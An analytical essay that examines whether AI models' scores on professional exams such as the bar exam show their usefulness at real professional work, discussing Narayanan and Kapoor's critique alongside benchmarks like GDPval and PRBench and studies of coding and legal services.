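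Many benchmark makers don't check any of this. Bean and colleagues used keywords and an AI model to narrow down 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences, then had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of those papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2% reused material from human exams or other existing sources. These percentages are approximate because the experts agreed only moderately on the sample of papers that two of them reviewed separately.

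Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, to show how reusing a human exam can go wrong. AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. This makes sense for students, but a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers, which language models have struggled with. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers explain why a task represents the ability they care about, and that they repeat questions in different wordings, which human exams rarely do.

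### People cram too

A reader reasonably asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether all standardized tests are bogus. They answered that models memorize far more than people do. This is true, but the 2026 proofs make it a less persuasive answer than it was, because a model with an enormous memory may also reason well.

Professions use exams as one check among several on people who already have a lot in common. The typical bar candidate has spent at least seven years in higher education, according to Katz and colleagues. A new doctor works under supervision for years after medical school. Employers can assume that a law graduate who passes the bar can also remember yesterday's meeting or notice that a client is upset, but they have to test a model for each of these abilities separately.

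GPT-4's results by subject show how an average can hide an unfamiliar mix of strengths. On the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 beat the average student by 20 percentage points in evidence law but trailed by six in torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Katz and colleagues found that it ranked the correct answer last of the four in about 15% of the torts questions.

### "Almost nothing"

In March 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that exam results reveal very little about a model's usefulness. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) strengthened this to "almost nothing". The later claim is too strong, at least for comparing one model with another. Successive OpenAI models scored 34%, 45%, 49% and 76% on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions. Between ChatGPT and GPT-4, the average essay mark rose from 3.0 to 4.2 and the practical mark from 2.8 to 4.2. Models that improved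 this much on three different kinds of legal task probably also got better at legal work.

Still, these results all come from one exam and one company's models, and GPT-4 did not improve on GRE Writing. The hospital comparison found no overall link between exam scores and performance on cases, but it was too small to rule one out. A study would need many more than seven models to show whether exam gains track general ability.

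Bad scores are easier to interpret than good ones. When the medical AI company OpenEvidence announced that its system had scored 100% on the USMLE, Kucharski asked in *Benchmark bickering* whether people would have dismissed a bad score because the exam was unrepresentative, or treated it as a weakness to fix. They should have treated it as a weakness, because a system that picks the wrong drug for a patient described in one tidy paragraph is unlikely to pick the right one from forty pages of notes. Picking the right drug in the exam doesn't show that the system can also find the patient's problem in those notes.

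## Measuring professional work instead of exam results

Narayanan and Kapoor ended their essay in AI Snake Oil by proposing better evidence than exam scores, roughly in this order:

1. Compare the model with professionals who can use the internet, as they can at work.
2. Have the model do real professional tasks, such as explaining a jargon-filled paper to readers from another field.
3. Study professionals who use AI tools to do their jobs.

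Narayanan and Kapoor wanted qualitative studies first, because the tools were so new that nobody knew which numbers to collect. For example, a Microsoft executive had reported that 40% of the code submitted by users of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, was AI-generated and unmodified. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that programmers copy and paste a lot of routine code anyway, so Copilot saved them almost no work if it was mainly writing that kind of code.

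In their 2024 paper on legal AI, Kapoor and colleagues gave the same ranking. They added that it is easy to check whether a model has sorted a request for legal advice into the right area of law, but much harder to check whether it has written a good legal filing, because competent lawyers disagree about strategy. People can therefore most easily overestimate AI on the tasks that would change the profession most.

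Narayanan and Kapoor also called studies that pit a professional against a bot "misguided", because the idea that ChatGPT can replace professionals "remains far-fetched". As evidence, they pointed out that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator.

The census example is weak because it counts occupations, not workers. Farming is still an occupation, but mechanization decimated the demand for farm labor, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) acknowledge in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. They also mention telegraph operators, whose job disappeared because people stopped needing telegraphs. The forecast isn't a good reason to avoid comparing professionals with bots either, since such a comparison is one way to test the forecast.

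### Professional questions with a marking scheme

In November 2025, Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, released *PRBench*, a large test of professional reasoning. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) asked 182 professionals to write 500 legal and 600 financial questions based on their own work or on what clients ask them, and discouraged exam-style questions. For each question, the expert also wrote a marking scheme of 10 to 30 true-or-false criteria with weights between −10 and 10. An answer could lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code, for instance. An AI model marked the answers and agreed with human experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

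The best of the 20 models scored 0.50 out of 1 on law and 0.51 on finance. On the harder half of the questions, GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro came first, with scores of 0.37 on law and 0.39 on finance. Models often made inaccurate judgments, or reached correct conclusions through incomplete reasoning that a client or colleague couldn't check.

These results support Narayanan and Kapoor, but less strongly than they first appear to. Akyürek and colleagues chose the harder half of the questions by taking those on which these same models had scored lowest. They also marked the answers against an ideal rather than against what lawyers would write, so a competent lawyer with limited time might also miss many of the points. And a question typed into a chat window leaves out most of the work that surrounds it in practice, such as getting the facts from a client who doesn't know which ones matter.

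Surge AI, which makes and sells AI evaluations, compares exam-style questions with work more directly. Physicians, attorneys, bankers and other professionals wrote its 100 tasks around the documents they read at work, such as loan agreements and discharge summaries. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% on these tasks, compared with 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts this sort of gap. Still, the two percentages aren't on a common scale, and benchmark makers have a reason to pick tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) even advertise a top score of 12% on their test, which covers law, finance and other fields, as the sign of a "true frontier-level benchmark". Low scores like these show that models can't do some professional tasks, but not how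 much of a professional's week those tasks take up.

### Models against experienced professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses professionals' own work as the standard. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience turned their work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

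For 220 of the tasks, other people from the same occupation compared a model's work with the human's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

GPT-4o matched or beat the professional only 13.7% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. This is good evidence of a gap between exam performance and job performance in the GPT-4 era. But Claude Opus 4.1, released about 15 months after GPT-4o, reached 47.6%, and later results put the best model at roughly 74%. If the bar exam result exaggerated what AI could do in 2023, it exaggerates what later models can do much less.

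A more recent ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that runs its own version of GDPval. It gives models Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates players by their results against each other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. On the standard Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of head-to-head comparisons, so the two are nearly tied. The ratings don't show how often either model would beat a professional, so they don't extend the series above.

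When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model likely marked the onset of artificial general intelligence (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI defines this as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GDPval is OpenAI's own attempt to measure such work, but the company reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

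Even a model with a perfect score would be untested on much of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues give the model everything it needs in the prompt, whereas a professional often has to work out what the task is. The models did worse with less context. The test also excludes physical work and tasks that depend on confidential personal data, proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or talking to other people.

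On the other hand, a model can be useful well before it wins most comparisons. Suppose a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and redoes the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The professional's expected time is

review time + (1 − chance of a good result) × time to do it alone

If we treat the 47.6% as the chance of a good result and allow one hour for review, a seven-hour task takes 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours, on average. This illustrative calculation assumes that the reviewer can recognize good work, which is less certain than it sounds, because the experts in GDPval agreed with each other in only 71% of their comparisons.

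### What happens when professionals use the tools

Software is the best field for studying how AI affects working professionals, because programmers adopted it early. In their 2026 essay on software engineers, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI agents, models that carry out many steps on their own, led to an eightfold increase in lines of code written, but releases rose by only 30%.

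Narayanan and Kapoor explain this with what they call a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write it, and then test it and take responsibility for it. AI speeds up the writing but does much less for the rest. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If writing code makes up a share *f* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

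1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a July talk published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of the work. If that third (*f*) becomes 8 times faster (*s*), output rises by about 41%, which is not far from the 30% increase in releases. Even if coding and debugging were instant, output would rise by only 50%.

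However, the result depends heavily on *f*. Studies have found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, which would give gains of between about 9% and 114%. Writing eight times as many lines of code also doesn't mean writing good code eight times faster. In a separate set of conversations with coding agents, which developers chose to share, only 44% of the agents' code ended up in what the developers submitted.

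The GitHub figures illustrate why Narayanan and Kapoor wanted studies of people using AI. Someone who measured only the amount of code would have greatly overestimated the change in finished software. But the figures don't show that the other stages will stay slow. Narayanan and Kapoor say that capability gains alone won't remove those stages, because people will move on to harder decisions as AI takes over easier ones, and because society can choose to keep humans accountable. The second reason is partly a recommendation, and their prediction could fail if companies decided that AI could test and approve its own code safely enough.

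Some of the qualitative work that the 2023 essay called for has been done through "open-world evaluations", in which a researcher follows an agent through one long, messy task and describes what it did. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors objected in AI as Normal Technology that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs. The agents could also have copied an existing system, since simple operating systems are a common student project. Kapoor and his co-authors still accepted the episode as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck, and argued that it is practically impossible to test tasks of this length with benchmarks.

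### From ability to the obstacles around it

Over the next three years, Narayanan and Kapoor increasingly emphasized a different argument. In the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they accepted benchmarks as useful measures of progress in methods, meaning the underlying models, but argued against treating the scores as measures of progress in applications, the products people use at work. Better models have to become products, and people then have to adopt them and reorganize their work around them.

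For law, they moved further from the question of ability. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that even very capable AI may not get clients the results they want for less money. They give three reasons:

- **Regulation.** Most legal help from anyone who isn't a lawyer may count as the unauthorized practice of law. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to help people fill in a check-box form in debt lawsuits, and in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the order protecting it. A company offering an AI tool for the same purpose could face similar trouble.
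- **Opponents.** A lawsuit depends on being better than the other side. If both sides can produce more motions and document requests, both may spend as much as before. Digital search made reviewing documents easier, but large companies' average litigation costs in major cases still rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.
- **Human decisions.** Judges need time to decide cases, and clients need time to understand contracts. One legal scholar whom Curl and colleagues cite expects AI to increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold.

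The second reason is the most persuasive because it applies however good the model is, though not to work like estate planning, where there is no opponent. The evidence from digitization is suggestive at best, as Curl and colleagues admit, since many other things could have raised litigation costs in those years. They also point out that AI could cut costs without doing any legal work. According to a 2017 survey, lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work, and much of the rest on finding clients and administration.

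They repeat the old criticism of benchmarks, but their main argument doesn't depend on it. A model could do excellent legal work without lowering legal fees, so high fees in 2030 wouldn't prove that Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the bar exam.

Others have also made Narayanan and Kapoor's point about lawyers' work. Bloomberg Tax's *ChatGPT almost passed the bar but competent lawyers do much more* adds that the time limits on the exam's written tasks are too short to test legal writing well. Stanford Law School's *Overcoming Turing* (2023) calls the bar exam "a far cry" from assessing good legal work. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martinez concluded from GPT-4's weak essay results that language models struggle with the tasks that most resemble a lawyer's daily work.

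Katz, who had run the exam, gave a reasonable answer to such criticism in Wilkins's *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*. He said he didn't "really care about the bar exam, per se", and that the result helped people see that AI could do some of the tasks lawyers do. This claim is more modest than the one in his university's press release, and GDPval's later results fit it well.

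The 2025 restatement reached a wider audience. Prospect called it an important paper that had received much less hype than the predictions of AI's prophets. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell thought its title could become a slogan for legal scholars. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* took up the argument about benchmarks and added that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble complex professional work.

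AI companies now promote different results too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page leads with computer use, software engineering and professional work. This change may have had nothing to do with the essay, since older tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

### How fast ability becomes useful work

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, debated Narayanan in April 2025 (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). Cotra thinks that gains made in the lab could reach real work much sooner than Narayanan expects. AI companies can train models cheaply on code, games and simulations, and if enough of that skill transfers to other work, a model that would otherwise need ten million real examples to become a lawyer might need only ten thousand. Cotra also suspects that models are unreliable mainly because they are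 bad at noticing and correcting their own mistakes, so a model that learned to do this might become reliable in many jobs at once.

Narayanan answered that much of the learning has to happen inside real organizations, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. But he said he would change his mind if a model learned a real-world skill, such as "drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client", mostly in the lab. Cotra suggested another such result, a general personal assistant by 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want to use it. Narayanan agreed that this would be "a big shift".

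By late 2026 this assistant was at least much closer. OpenAI says that Astra can fill in online forms, organize a calendar, and do research and summarize it in an email draft. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scores 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task. Whether that is good enough depends on how predictable its failures are. If an assistant always fails the same quarter of tasks, people can still use it for the rest, but if it fails at random, it is much harder to trust with a flight booking.

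Narayanan's team has tried to measure this difference. In a July 2026 talk, he reported that models' accuracy had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points (AI as Normal Technology). Reliability includes giving consistent results, coping with small changes, knowing when a task has gone wrong, and failing in ways that people can undo. These findings support his side of the debate, but he gave the talk before Astra's release, so they don't settle whether newer models have the same weakness.

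In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that exam results showed much about real tasks. But three years later, in an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan said that AI will do any task in the economy that people can specify precisely enough. He said human jobs will consist of what is left, including working out what to do next.

This makes the difference between exams and jobs harder to test. If a job is whatever AI can't yet do, no list of tasks, however realistic, could show that AI can do the job. Employment figures are a better check. In a paper Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Federal Reserve economists found that the number of US software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI.
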